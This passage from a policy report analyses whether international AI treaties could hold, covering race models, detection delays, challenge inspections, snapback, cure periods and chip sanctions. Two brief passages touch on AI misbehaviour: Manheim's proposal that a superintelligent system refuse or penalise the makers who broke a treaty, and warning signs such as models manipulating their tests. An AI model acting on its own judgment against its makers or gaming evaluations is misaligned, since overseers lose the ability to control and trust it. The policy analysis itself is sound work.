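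Abraham and colleagues find the same division in their simplest model. Two identical countries choose once, simultaneously, between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. One of them is certain to reach AGI first. Acceleration by either imposes a shared cost on both, and mutual restraint is stable only if that cost exceeds the expected gain from accelerating alone. If AGI is worth 10 to the winner and 2 to the loser, and accelerating against a careful rival raises a country's chance of winning from 50% to 75%, the expected gain is a quarter of 8, or 2. If the shared cost is 1, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, and both accelerate although both would prefer that neither did. If the cost is 3, mutual restraint is stable, but so is mutual acceleration.

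In the repeated version of the game, countries also earn returns from ordinary AI while they wait for AGI. Restraint can last if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round and steady development earns both countries more in the meantime than a race would. Restraint becomes harder to sustain as AGI gets closer, which is when an agreement would matter most.

In the preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) let the two countries differ in capability, and the harm from losing control can exceed the benefit of winning. Each country either pauses or races towards superintelligence, AI far better than humans at almost all economically relevant tasks. They assume that a country that races and wins has a 15% chance of catastrophe, based on surveys of AI researchers.

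By their formulas, if the two states are equally capable, the winner takes everything, and uncertainty about the technology is low, a mutual pause is stable once both governments believe that losing control is at least about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. For a state to pause even while its rival races, it has to believe that losing control is at least about 8.9 times as bad. Between those values, each state should do whatever it expects the other to do. Reducing the winner's advantage by 30% lowers the first threshold to about 0.8. When one state is well ahead, it is also possible that the leader pauses while the laggard races to overtake it.

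The model's assumptions favor a moratorium more than they first appear to. Pausing in the model means giving up speed for complete safety, and one of the two countries still eventually gets superintelligence, so a country that pauses can still win. This is closer to careful development than to a ban. The countries also choose only once, so the model doesn't include detection delays or punishment.

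### A dispute about payoffs

Much of the argument over whether an AI agreement could hold is about which of these games governments are playing. The sceptics think the prize is enormous and the loser cannot respond. The 2026 post *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* quotes Hunter Ash as an example of this view. Ash contrasts AI with nuclear weapons. With AI, he says, "They win and you lose", and the losing country can't then build its own system in retaliation. He also thinks a treaty would be nearly impossible to enforce. In the terms used above, he expects T to last for ever and L to be long.

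The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that Roussel and colleagues quote, warned that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". That is a good reason not to pause alone, but it counts against a mutual pause only if China could cheat for long enough to gain the same advantage.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that a race would be so dangerous that states would prefer mutual restraint to cheating. It calls this a trust dilemma and concludes that an agreement could work with verification that is far from perfect. Suppose, for example, that mutual restraint is worth 3 to each state, cheating on a restrained rival is worth 2, an open race is worth 1, and restraint while the rival races is worth 0. A state should then comply if it thinks its rival is at least 50% likely to comply. If mutual restraint were worth 6, a 20% chance would be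 enough. Inspections would only have to raise each state's confidence above that threshold. But the argument depends on states valuing mutual restraint more than cheating on a restrained rival, and a sceptic would rank them the other way round.

Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also written for RAND, reaches more pessimistic results in most of his games. In the first, the United States and China would both grow fastest by cooperating, yet they end up sabotaging each other. Adding "wonder weapons", repeated play or the option of a preemptive strike makes the outcome worse. Repetition makes cooperation possible in the textbook game, but it helps only if a state that loses one round can still punish the other in the next. Root finds conditions that might allow cooperation when he adds risks that accumulate and threaten both countries, such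 as misuse or loss of control.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are coming to see those risks as more serious. They cite expert statements, opinion polls, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety and the creation of national safety institutes. This is fairly weak evidence about what governments would give up. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and a government can fund a testing institute without slowing any company. Public opinion is also a poor guide to how a security council would rank losing to a rival against losing control of a machine. And if Washington thinks that T is below R but Beijing does not, Beijing's temptation alone can break the agreement.

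Some policies could change the payoffs. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. If a country could withstand a rival's breakthrough, the rival would gain less from cheating, and the country would have more time to respond.

### What slow detection does to a pause

Two papers by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh examine detection more closely. Both model companies, but suggest that the results may also apply to the United States and China. The first, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), models two developers that each advance until they stop for good. Every advance adds to the risk of a disaster that would end both developers' profits. If each sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point, provided the risk eventually outweighs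 the gain from going on alone. If each finds out only after a very long delay, a developer that stops cannot expect its rival to follow in time. Racing for ever, which is certain to end in disaster, can then become self-enforcing.

Faster detection doesn't always help in that model. When the developers are also unsure whether their rival is rational, moderately faster detection can lead each to wait for proof that the other has stopped, which eliminates an equilibrium in which both stop immediately. Even faster detection restores that equilibrium. This is a reason for states to stop on an agreed date, because if each promises to stop only after the other has, neither will stop.

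The later paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), models two developers that can slow down and speed up again while safety research advances steadily. When risk is low, both race; when it is high, restraint is the only equilibrium of the kind the paper mainly studies; in between, either can happen. The paper then assumes that each developer's newest capabilities stay hidden until it deploys them. The longer the lag between development and deployment, the larger the lead a cheater can build before its rival reacts, and the harder restraint is to sustain. An agreement that monitors only released models would have this weakness.

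*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) presents the model closest to a treaty between states. A leader and a follower six months behind agree to stop improving their AI while they continue safety research. Their computing power doubles every six months during the pause. If the follower secretly resumed improving its AI on the first day, it would need 12 months to catch the paused leader. After a year of compliance by both, it would need only 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7, because it would start with more chips. The leader's time to respond shrinks even though the visible gap has not changed.

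In Gan's model, monitoring produces findings at random moments, and each country can pay for more of it. The payoffs are 3.2 for successful cheating, 2.5 for mutual restraint and 1 for an open race. Mutual restraint then holds only if the chance of catching a cheater in time is at least (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1), or 32%. The same formula gives the minimum discount factor in the repeated game. As the window for a response shrinks, reaching 32% takes more intensive monitoring, until the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to either side. In the main example, this happens after 18.9 months.

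That date depends heavily on the assumptions. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement can last until month 31.8 of a planned 36. If it costs twice as much, the agreement cannot begin. At the original cost, an agreement also cannot begin if the follower has as much computing power as the leader but is six months behind in capability, because the follower would catch up in 4.4 months and the example requires a window of at least 6.9. If both countries do equal, verified safety research, the pause becomes more valuable and the agreement in the main example lasts until month 25.5. Gan says that no evidence guides some of the national values behind the payoffs. Still, the analysis gives a reason to limit chips as well as training, because a treaty with fixed inspection rules grows weaker as chips accumulate.

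Gan also finds that although a 32% chance of detection is enough to make cheating unattractive on average, a state that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Few defence ministries would consider that safe. In Gan's example, the follower overtakes the leader while the leader is paused, but the leader still reaches the most advanced level first if it restarts on schedule. Cheating is therefore decisive only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for instance because a state can exploit it before the other recovers.

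Danger to the cheater also has a drawback. Arden's threat is to restart its own program, but if an open race is likely enough to end in catastrophe, Arden would be better off staying paused and accepting second place, and Corvia could work this out. In Gan's scenario where a race carries an 80% risk of catastrophe, the threat is not believable for the first six months, and the agreement can hold only between about month 6 and month 10. Shared danger makes restraint easier when it mainly lowers the value of cheating, but it protects the cheater when its main effect is to make retaliation too dangerous.

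### Manheim's proposal to punish the winner

*Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks* (Manheim, 2026) addresses the decisive-lead problem by proposing a broad public agreement that anyone who breaks an AI treaty should suffer more than they gained. The superintelligent system that the cheater built would impose the punishment. If that system shared ordinary human ideas of fairness and learned that its makers had broken the treaty to create it, it could refuse to reward them or could penalise them. Publicising the agreement widely beforehand would make it hard to keep out of the system's training data.

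This punishment would still be possible after a state gained a decisive lead, when other states could no longer punish it. Suppose winning is worth 5 a month to Corvia, but its own AI system might punish it, leaving it with 0. Corvia would then expect less from winning than the 3 a month it gets from complying if it put the chance of punishment above 40%.

The threat may not be credible, because the punisher does not exist yet and so cannot promise anything, and the states that announce the norm cannot bind it. A cheating government would also control the system's training. It would probably try to build a system that obeys its orders, and could test it for disloyalty before relying on it. Manheim accepts that a system might follow its creators and ignore earlier commitments, but thinks that creating one would be self-defeating because nobody could trust it. A government confident enough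 to cheat may well disagree. Also, once the system exists, punishing its makers cannot undo the breach, so the system would have to value keeping a threat that other people had made on its behalf. Manheim claims only that the norm would shift incentives at the margin and reinforce other agreements. If so, states would give up little by adopting it, but a state could not safely stop its own program because of it.

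### Wagman's pact without trust

Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, chaired the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) accepts that the two countries will not agree on surveillance, censorship or military AI. But she thinks they can agree on avoiding catastrophe, because neither gains from losing control of a system that can copy itself or help someone cause a biological disaster.

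Wagman would have them negotiate which warning signs should slow or stop specified work before anyone reaches the dangerous capability, and leave the general speed of AI development alone. The signs could include a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, more sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their tests, or an unusual jump in the use of computing power. She regards perfect verification as impossible and aims to make cheating detectable enough, and damaging enough to the cheater, that complying is the rational choice. This is the same reasoning as in the repeated game, where detection shortens L and penalties lower what the cheater receives afterwards.

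She is right that the formula does not require Arden to like or believe Corvia. But both must trust the monitoring, and several of her warning signs would appear first inside a company, where a rival government cannot see them. The comparison with money laundering is also limited. A country that shelters launderers earns money every year but remains exposed to pressure from other countries, whereas one that breaks an AI agreement could gain a capability that lets it resist that pressure.

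Her proposal's best answer to that last problem is to brake early. If both countries stop while the dangerous capability is still a year or more of work away, each has time to notice if the other cheats. But both also give up more of the benefits of AI, which makes compliance less valuable. If an early brake reduced R from 3 to 2 in the original example, cheating would have to be detected within 2.7 months instead of 6.6 at d = 0.9.

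## Deciding that a party has broken the agreement, and allowing time to correct it

When Arden's intelligence service spots what looks like a forbidden training run in Corvia, Arden has to convince the other parties. Corvia may deny that the run exists, or say the chips are running a finished model for customers. Corvia can keep training while the parties argue, so a slow procedure lengthens the delay that makes cheating worthwhile, but a hasty one may punish a government for a clerical error or for something it never did.

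### From complaint to finding in the MIRI draft

Under Article XI of the MIRI draft, a party with a concern about another party notifies it and sends a copy to the Executive Council and to the Director-General, who heads the draft's technical body. The other party has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days from the same notice to explain itself. Scher and colleagues adapted this procedure from the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, which allows ten days for an explanation. They shortened the time because digital developments spread so quickly, and they think even five days may be too long.

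If Arden is not satisfied with the explanation, it can ask the Council for help. The Council shares what it knows, and can have the technical body gather more documents or hold closed sessions with experts. It can also order a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a site where a party suspects a breach. Under Article X, this requires credible information about dangerous AI activity and the Council's consensus. Corvia then has 24 hours to let the inspectors in. Meanwhile, officials from another party may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it.

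Corvia could hardly remove thousands of heavy servers in 24 hours with foreign officials at the gate, but it could delete records or replace the training run with innocent work. The officials might find a portable drive containing the trained model, but they would not notice Corvia sending the same model over a network.

Two other rules make it harder for a rival to use inspections for spying or harassment. Both Corvia and Arden must approve the inspectors, and no party has to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year unless the Council agrees by consensus to raise the limit. The approval rule also lets Corvia stall by objecting to proposed inspectors, so the draft requires the technical body and the parties to keep lists of approved inspectors ready.

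If the Council finds a violation, it can require extra monitoring, make Corvia give up AI hardware, or call for penalties. The list of measures does not mention deleting the model that Corvia trained, although the wording allows other steps. The draft does not include a cure period, the time a party has to correct a breach before a penalty follows. Scher and colleagues hope that the procedure is fast enough for parties to wait for a ruling before they act on their own. That seems optimistic, because the draft sets deadlines for the accused party but none for the Council's finding.

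### When the accused has a veto

The Council can work by consensus when the accused is Corvia, but consensus becomes a problem when the accused is the United States or China, its first two members. Even if Arden has good evidence that an American company is training above the cap, the United States must approve any inspection or finding. Each member can also veto the technical body's decisions, including an order to pause a run. A member could also use these powers to protect its friends. For example, the United States could protect a company in Britain.

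The practical defence of this arrangement is that neither country would join an agreement that let others rule that it had broken the terms. Under the draft, each country also runs its own verification effort, and the technical body must give both everything it learns, unfiltered. If China hid a large cluster, the United States would not need a Council finding to know about it or to respond. Between the two countries, the agreement would work much like the nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow, under which each side judged the other's compliance for itself.

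This does little for everyone else. Arden has no vote and no right to the unfiltered data, so it would depend on what Washington or Beijing chose to tell it. If both found it convenient to overlook a breach, Arden could complain but could not get an inspection.

In a council of two, taking away the accused's vote would leave the accuser as the only judge. Neither China nor the United States would accept a rule that let the other alone find it guilty. The agreement would need either more members on the Council or someone else to make the finding.

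### A large majority to stop an inspection

The parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention elect a council of 41 members for two-year terms. A party that wants a challenge inspection sends its request to this council and to the Director-General of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the convention. The Director-General checks that the request is complete and begins preparing the inspection. The accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive.

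Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX*, the council can stop a requested inspection within 12 hours of receiving the request, but only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope. Stopping it takes 31 votes, three-quarters of all the council's members, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. If both sit on the council, 31 of the other 39 members would have to agree. An accused state therefore needs broad support on the council to keep inspectors out, whereas under the MIRI draft a Council member needs only its own vote.

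The convention's rules on the inspectors are also stricter. According to the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, the Director-General chooses the team and must leave out nationals of both states. But inspectors can wait longer to get inside. At a site that the state has not declared, the two sides may argue for days about the perimeter, and the state has up to 108 hours after the team arrives in the country to grant access, or five days in total with the 12 hours' notice.

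Some of its safeguards would not suit AI at all. To protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, the inspected state may cover sensitive equipment and log off its computers, but in a data centre the computers are the evidence inspectors need. People leaving a chemical site are also exempt from searches, which makes less sense when inspectors are looking for a file rather than tonnes of chemicals. The MIRI draft allows such searches.

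After the inspection, all parties receive the inspectors' report, whatever the council decides to do about it. Under the MIRI draft, by contrast, the inspectors report to the Executive Council, which does not have to share their findings with the other parties. A government in Arden's position would probably value the right to see the report almost as much as a vote.

Deciding that a party has broken the Chemical Weapons Convention takes fewer votes than stopping an inspection. The convention's *Article VIII* requires two-thirds of all Executive Council members for decisions of substance, or 28 votes. The OPCW's *Executive Council* page notes that in practice the members have generally tried to reach consensus, but they can vote if they don't reach it. In July 2020 they voted on Syria's possession and use of chemical weapons. Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating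 the Chemical Weapons Convention* gives the result as 29 to 3, with 9 abstentions, one vote more than the decision needed. Russia voted against the decision, which would have vetoed it in the Security Council.

The convention also provides a cure period but does not fix its length. The council can ask a state to put matters right "within a specified time", and it gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and the facilities involved in several attacks. If a state misses the deadline, the conference of all the parties can impose penalties. In especially grave and urgent cases, the council must refer the matter directly to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council, where the permanent members regain the veto they lack under the convention.

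Governments have been reluctant to use the inspection rule, which weakens it. In the convention's first 25 years, no party requested a challenge inspection, although several accused others of cheating. A request can reveal what the accuser's spies know, and an inspection that finds nothing helps the accused. An AI agreement that relied only on challenge inspections could have the same problem, which is a good reason to also monitor declared data centres continuously, as the MIRI draft requires.

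The voting rule would also need adjusting for a smaller council. On a council of eleven, a three-quarters majority is nine votes, and only nine members could vote because the accuser and the accused would be excluded. A single ally of the accuser could therefore prevent the council from blocking even an abusive request for an inspection. With seven members or fewer, the council could not block any inspection, because there would be fewer eligible voters than votes required. A council of perhaps fifteen or twenty would avoid these problems, but it would require Washington and Beijing to give up far more control than they would under the MIRI draft.

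### The Iran snapback

In 2015, the UN Security Council adopted another way to get around the veto. That year Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program in return for relief from sanctions, under the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), an agreement with six world powers and the EU. Resolution 2231 endorsed the deal, lifted the UN's earlier sanctions, and included a procedure for restoring them, known as snapback.

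The procedure starts when a participant in the deal notifies the Security Council of what it believes to be "significant non-performance", which it does not have to prove. Any member of the Council then has ten days to propose a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. FDD (2020), a Washington think tank critical of the deal, explains that the Council's president must propose one if no member does. If the Council does not adopt such a resolution within 30 days of the notification, the old sanctions return.

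Permanent members of the Security Council can normally veto new sanctions, but here the vote is on continuing sanctions relief, so a veto ends the relief. Russia and China could vote for the resolution Iran needed, but Britain, France or the United States could veto it.

France, Germany and Britain first used the deal's own dispute procedure on 14 January 2020, according to the United Nations (2025). On 12 August 2025 they told the Council that the conditions for snapback were met, and on 28 August they gave formal notice. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief* records that only four of the fifteen members voted in September to keep the relief, too few to pass the resolution even without a veto. The sanctions returned on 27 September, thirty days after the notice. The Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolutions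 on Iran* gives the date as 28 September, probably because it was evening in New York but already the next day in Europe.

A treaty can set a deadline for a vote, but it can't easily make governments willing to start the process. Here, the automatic part of the procedure took exactly as long as the resolution said it would. But the three governments took more than five and a half years from the first formal dispute to decide to use it, and they acted only weeks before their right to do so was due to expire.

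Snapback also produced two disputes that better drafting might have prevented. The United States left the deal in 2018 but tried to restore the sanctions in August 2020, as the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program and UN Sanctions Reimposition* (2026) recounts. Resolution 2231 listed the United States by name as a participant, and the United States argued in a paper in the records of the United Nations (2020) that leaving the deal could not remove a right the resolution had given it. Most of the Council disagreed, and the sanctions stayed lifted. The second dispute, in 2025, was about which step had to come first. One letter in the records of the United Nations (2025) argued that a complaint had to start in the deal's own dispute procedure before it could reach the Council. Russia said the Europeans had no legal grounds for using snapback, and it did not accept the result.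 An AI agreement with a similar clause should specify whether a state that has withdrawn can still use it, and which steps must come first.

The parties could copy the idea by making a benefit end after a complaint unless they vote to continue it. Suppose they relax their controls on chip sales to Corvia when it joins. After a complaint that Corvia has broken the agreement, the controls would return in 30 days unless the parties voted to keep them relaxed, so Corvia's allies could not keep them relaxed by blocking a vote.

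Snapback removes the accused state's veto by letting the accuser decide whether the agreement has been broken. Under Resolution 2231, it was enough for one participant to believe that Iran had broken the deal. Between the United States and China, such a rule would allow either to end the other's benefits for any reason, and both would know this before signing. The rule is more promising where several states must complain together, or where independent inspectors must first confirm the facts. Even then, it can only withdraw benefits. It cannot stop a training run, and a large data centre can do a lot of training in the 30 days that Resolution 2231 allowed before sanctions returned.

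### Help before penalties

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, treats a breach more like a problem to solve. Another party or the treaty's secretariat can raise it, and a party can report itself if it cannot comply despite its best efforts. An accused party normally has three months to reply. A committee of ten parties then looks for an amicable solution and sends its recommendations to a meeting of all the parties, which decides. Committee members involved in the case take no part in writing or adopting the recommendations.

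The parties' list of possible responses starts with help, such as money, training, technology or assistance with collecting data, followed by formal cautions and then the suspension of rights. Usually the state in breach agrees to a plan with dates and yearly limits, and the others treat it as a party in good standing while it keeps to the plan.

Russia was the hardest early case. In 1995 it said it would miss the January 1996 deadline for ending production of the main ozone-depleting chemicals. The other parties asked it for a detailed plan and for data, and foreign donors paid to close the factories. Russia stopped producing those chemicals at the end of 2000. On a strict reading, it was in breach for almost five years, but penalties probably would not have closed the factories any sooner, since the government was short of money.

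The approach suits breaches caused by a lack of capacity. The MIRI draft gives each party 120 days to find every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents on its territory and bring it into a declared facility. A small country with few specialists could easily miss that deadline without hiding anything, and a visit from the technical body's experts would help more than a penalty.

It also gives governments a reason to report their own violations. The MIRI draft requires a party that discovers a forbidden run to report and halt it, but does not promise more lenient treatment in return. A government that has just learned that one of its companies broke the cap might prefer to deal with it quietly. If prompt reporting led to help and a plan, the government would have less reason to hide the run.

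The comparison with ozone fails for deliberate training runs. A factory that makes too much of a chemical one year can make less the next, and the ozone layer slowly recovers once production stops. But a company that trains a forbidden model still has it, even if it trains less the next year.

### Three months by default

If an agreement has no procedure of its own, Article 65 of the Vienna Convention applies when a party wants to suspend or end the treaty because another has broken it. The party must tell the others in writing what it intends to do and why, then wait at least three months, "except in cases of special urgency". If no one objects, it may go ahead. If a party objects, they must look for a peaceful settlement, and the Convention provides for conciliation if they have not reached one within a year.

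The accusing party must wait before it responds, and the accused party can use that time to correct the alleged breach, so the waiting period is a cure period by default. A party does not have to wait if its response is only to stop selling goods it never promised to sell.

The United States signed the Vienna Convention but never ratified it, so Article 65 binds it only to the extent that the rule is also customary international law. Hungary and Slovakia agreed that it broadly is in a case about dams on the Danube. In May 1992, Hungary had given six days' notice that it was ending the treaty on the dams. The International Court of Justice held in 1997 that this was premature, largely because the breach Hungary relied on had not yet happened.

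The Convention does not define special urgency. If Corvia were training a very large model, Arden would surely claim special urgency and Corvia reply that nothing had gone wrong yet. The negotiators could avoid this argument by specifying in the agreement which breaches are urgent. To do that, they need to know how much training a party could do while the others wait.

### How much training fits into a cure period

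A data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents performs 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations a second, assuming the same useful rate as before of 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> for each chip. It passes the MIRI draft's cap of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP after 25,000 seconds, or about seven hours. In five days (432,000 seconds), it reaches about 1.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The table gives the same calculation for other sizes and waiting periods.

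| Chips (H100-equivalents) | Time to pass 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | FLOP after 5 days | FLOP after 30 days | FLOP after 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 2.8 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 1.7 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 5.0 × 10<sup>22</sup> |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 1.7 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 1.0 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 3.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| 10,000 | 2.9 days | 1.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 1.0 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 3.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
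| 100,000 | 7 hours | 1.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 1.0 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 3.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> |

These times may be too long. Scher and colleagues assume that the chips use 8-bit numbers, which roughly doubles their speed, and run at half their peak. Under these assumptions, sixteen chips would reach the cap in two years instead of five, and 100,000 would reach it in under three hours.

Sixteen chips would not be an emergency under either assumption, because even after the Vienna Convention's three months they would have done only about a twentieth of the computation that the cap allows. With 100,000 chips, Corvia would pass the cap well before it had to acknowledge Arden's complaint. By the time its explanation was due, it could have trained a model with 17 times the permitted computation, which is more than four times what DeepSeek-R1 took. After three months, it could have used about 310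 times the permitted amount.

So no exchange of letters can prevent a large data centre from breaking the cap. Only checks before and during the run can do that, such as the advance approval and on-site monitoring in the MIRI draft. A fast procedure can still limit how far the run goes, which matters because a model trained at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP will usually be much more capable than one trained at 2 × 10<sup>24</sup>.

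### What can wait and what must stop

A cure period suits a breach that does no further harm while the party corrects it. Under the MIRI draft, each party must update its register of chip clusters at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips. If Corvia sends its register two weeks late, or lists the wrong serial numbers, the other parties could reasonably give it 30 days to correct this, if inspectors can meanwhile confirm where the chips are and how they are being used. They could often allow a similar period for missing test results if the company has not yet released the model. A late incident report needs a deadline of hours or days, because the other governments may be exposed to the same fault.

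The length of the correction period should depend on both the type of breach and the computing power involved. Wrong entries for 20 chips and for 20,000 chips are the same type of breach, but 20,000 chips could train a model at about 20 times the cap in 30 days. The agreement could require the owner of that many chips to switch them off until inspectors had counted them.

Three kinds of conduct should lead to an immediate halt: a training run that appears to exceed the cap, a large cluster outside monitored facilities, and interference with inspectors or their equipment. The MIRI draft already provides for some of this by requiring a party to halt a forbidden run on discovering it, and to switch off chips when the technical body cannot verify how they are being used. But Corvia can avoid the first duty by denying that it has discovered anything, and a member of the Executive Council can veto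 the technical body's decision.

A better rule would require a pause as soon as a complaint met an agreed standard of evidence, before anyone had ruled on it. Developers routinely save their progress during training and can resume later, so a mistaken pause mostly causes delay. If renting a chip costs $2 an hour, leaving 100,000 idle for five days costs $24 million. That is a lot for a company but little for a government that believes the cap protects it from catastrophe.

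A hostile government could abuse the rule by having the same site inspected repeatedly. If all 20 of a year's inspections were at that site, and each paused work for five days, the site would stand idle for 100 days. The Chemical Weapons Convention partly addresses this problem by letting its council consider whether a state that abuses the right to inspections should pay towards their cost. An AI agreement could include the cost of the idle chips in that charge.

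The parties would still have to decide who can lift the pause. The MIRI draft lets the Director-General change the training thresholds at once when waiting would pose a security risk, but the change needs the Council's approval to last beyond 30 days. A pause could also take effect at once but, as in the Iran snapback, continue for a fixed time unless the Council agreed to end it. Neither the United States nor China could then use its veto to escape a pause, though either could use it to stop the Council from ending one early.

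Corvia might ignore the order, but the other parties would discover this much faster than they could settle the original complaint. Inspectors need access to records that Corvia controls to show that a run exceeds 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, whereas they may need little more than a meter on the power supply to see whether a data centre of 100,000 chips has stopped work.

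## Sanctions and loss of access to chips and markets

If a member country ignores an order to stop training an AI model, the other members have no police force to make it comply, but they can stop selling it chips, stop renting it computing power and refuse to buy its AI products. The effect depends on how much the country relies on this trade and whether it can find other suppliers and buyers.

### Exclusion as a way to enforce a treaty

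In *Outcasting*, Hathaway and Shapiro (2011) named this kind of enforcement "outcasting", which means "denying the disobedient the benefits of social cooperation and membership". They were responding to the old complaint that international law is not really law because no police force enforces it. They argue that legal systems, including medieval Iceland's, have often worked without police, and that states routinely enforce treaties by excluding violators from their benefits.

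The simplest sanction is for the injured state to withdraw the same benefit, in the same amount, from the state that broke the rules. If Corvia raises a tariff against Arden, Arden raises an equal one in return. Under a training cap, Arden would have to respond to a forbidden training run with one of its own, which would add to the danger the cap was meant to reduce. Arden does better to withhold something else, such as chips. Similarly, under the Montreal Protocol, a party that makes too much of an ozone-depleting chemical can lose its right to trade in such chemicals with the other parties, who don't retaliate by making more themselves.

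Hathaway and Shapiro match the design of the penalty to the problem. If excluding a state hurts those who do it, the treaty should make exclusion mandatory, since otherwise each party will leave it to the others. If the injured state is too weak to hurt the offender alone, every party should take part. If parties are too tempted to exclude others, the treaty should require a ruling first. A chip embargo on Corvia raises all three problems. It would cost the sellers money, Arden could not make it work alone, and chip companies in Belmark might welcome the exclusion of a competitor. By this reasoning, an AI agreement needs an embargo that binds every party once a common body has found a breach.

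Requiring a ruling before imposing a penalty brings back the problem of the veto, but some penalties don't need a ruling. Under the Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species, a party must turn away a listed animal or plant at the border if it lacks the right papers. No ruling is needed because the papers are a clear, public test and the only penalty is refusing that shipment. A country outside the convention can still trade if its documents meet an equivalent standard. Similarly, customs officers in Arden could refuse any shipment of AI chips that had no registration number. This would police the movement of chips automatically, but it would not reveal how the chips were used afterwards.

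Outcasting works only if the target still receives some cooperation that others can withdraw, and Hathaway and Shapiro thought Myanmar was already so isolated in 2011 that other states had little left to take away. They also acknowledge that outcasting is weaker when the outcast has to cooperate in its own punishment. A boycott needs only people who refuse to buy, whereas an order that a ship stay in port works only if the crew obeys or someone stops the ship by force.

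### A ladder of penalties

The possible penalties for breaking an AI agreement range from a public rebuke to a general trade embargo. The table lists them roughly in order of severity.

| Penalty | What the other parties do | Needs Corvia's cooperation? | Effect on a run already under way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reprimand | Publish a finding that Corvia broke the agreement | No | None |
| Extra monitoring | Put more inspectors or meters in its data centres | Yes | Shows whether the run continues |
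| Surrender of hardware | Take chips into custody or supervise their destruction | Yes | Stops it, if the chips are among those surrendered |
| Denial of cloud services | Cut off computing power that Corvian customers rent abroad | No | Stops it at once, if it uses rented chips |
| Denial of chips | Refuse new chips, spare parts and chip-making equipment | No | Very little |
| Trade and financial sanctions | Restrict other trade, freeze assets or block payments | No | None directly |

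An embargo on new chips leaves Corvia with the ones it has, which may be enough to finish a forbidden training run. Surrendering those chips would solve that problem, but it requires Corvia's cooperation. Corvia would probably cooperate only to avoid the harsher penalties listed below surrender in the table, so the embargo is mainly useful as a threat that gets Corvia to comply with the milder measures.

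Cloud services are the exception, because a provider in Arden can end a Corvian customer's session in minutes without sending anyone across a border. But the provider must know that the customer is Corvian, and a Corvian company could hide this by renting through a subsidiary in Dunmore. Corvia could also avoid the risk of being cut off by keeping sensitive work on its own machines.

Scher and colleagues list export controls, economic sanctions and visa bans among the means of enforcement in the MIRI draft, and would begin with diplomacy and sanctions before moving to direct disruption. They do not set a fixed penalty for each breach. Fixed penalties would make the response more predictable, and a government that had promised an embargo in advance would find it harder to back out when its own exporters complained. But a government considering a breach could also work out the penalty beforehand,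 and build a forbidden model if it thought the model was worth two years without new chips.

The repeated game gives a rough idea of how much access has to be worth to deter cheating. In the starting case, with a monthly discount factor of 0.9, the other parties had to catch Corvia within 6.6 months. Suppose trade with them is worth an extra 1 a month to Corvia for as long as they believe it is complying. Corvia then gets 4 a month instead of 3 for complying, 6 instead of 5 while cheating undetected, and still 1 after it is caught. The longest detection delay that still deters cheating rises to 8.7 months, or to 10.4 months if access is worth 2 a month.

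The threat of losing access to chips and markets is a weaker deterrent if cheating brings a decisive lead. If Corvia can expect 5 a month forever, the threat deters it only if access is worth at least 2 a month, even if the others catch it immediately.

### Chips for members only

Article VI of the MIRI draft makes access to AI chips a benefit of membership. The technical body must authorise and track every sale or transfer of these chips, with a presumption of approval when both sides are parties to the agreement and a presumption of denial when the buyer is not. A company in a member state would therefore need an unusually good reason to ship chips to a non-member.

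The technical body would track each chip from the factory to its installation in a declared facility. It would monitor the fabrication of the processor and its memory, then testing, packaging and assembly. Any factory it could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. This requirement would also apply to a factory that a party built for itself, which export rules alone would not cover.

Scher and colleagues aim their export controls mainly at states that stay outside the agreement. A party that breaks the agreement doesn't automatically count as an outsider, but the technical body could still refuse it chips, because approval is presumed rather than guaranteed. The United States and China, however, could each veto such a refusal.

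Taiwan also complicates the arrangement, because it makes most of the world's AI chips and China would not accept it as a party in its own right. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the approach already used for nuclear weapons. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it says it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it admits international inspectors under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. A similar approach seems workable for chip factories, provided that Beijing and Washington both want it.

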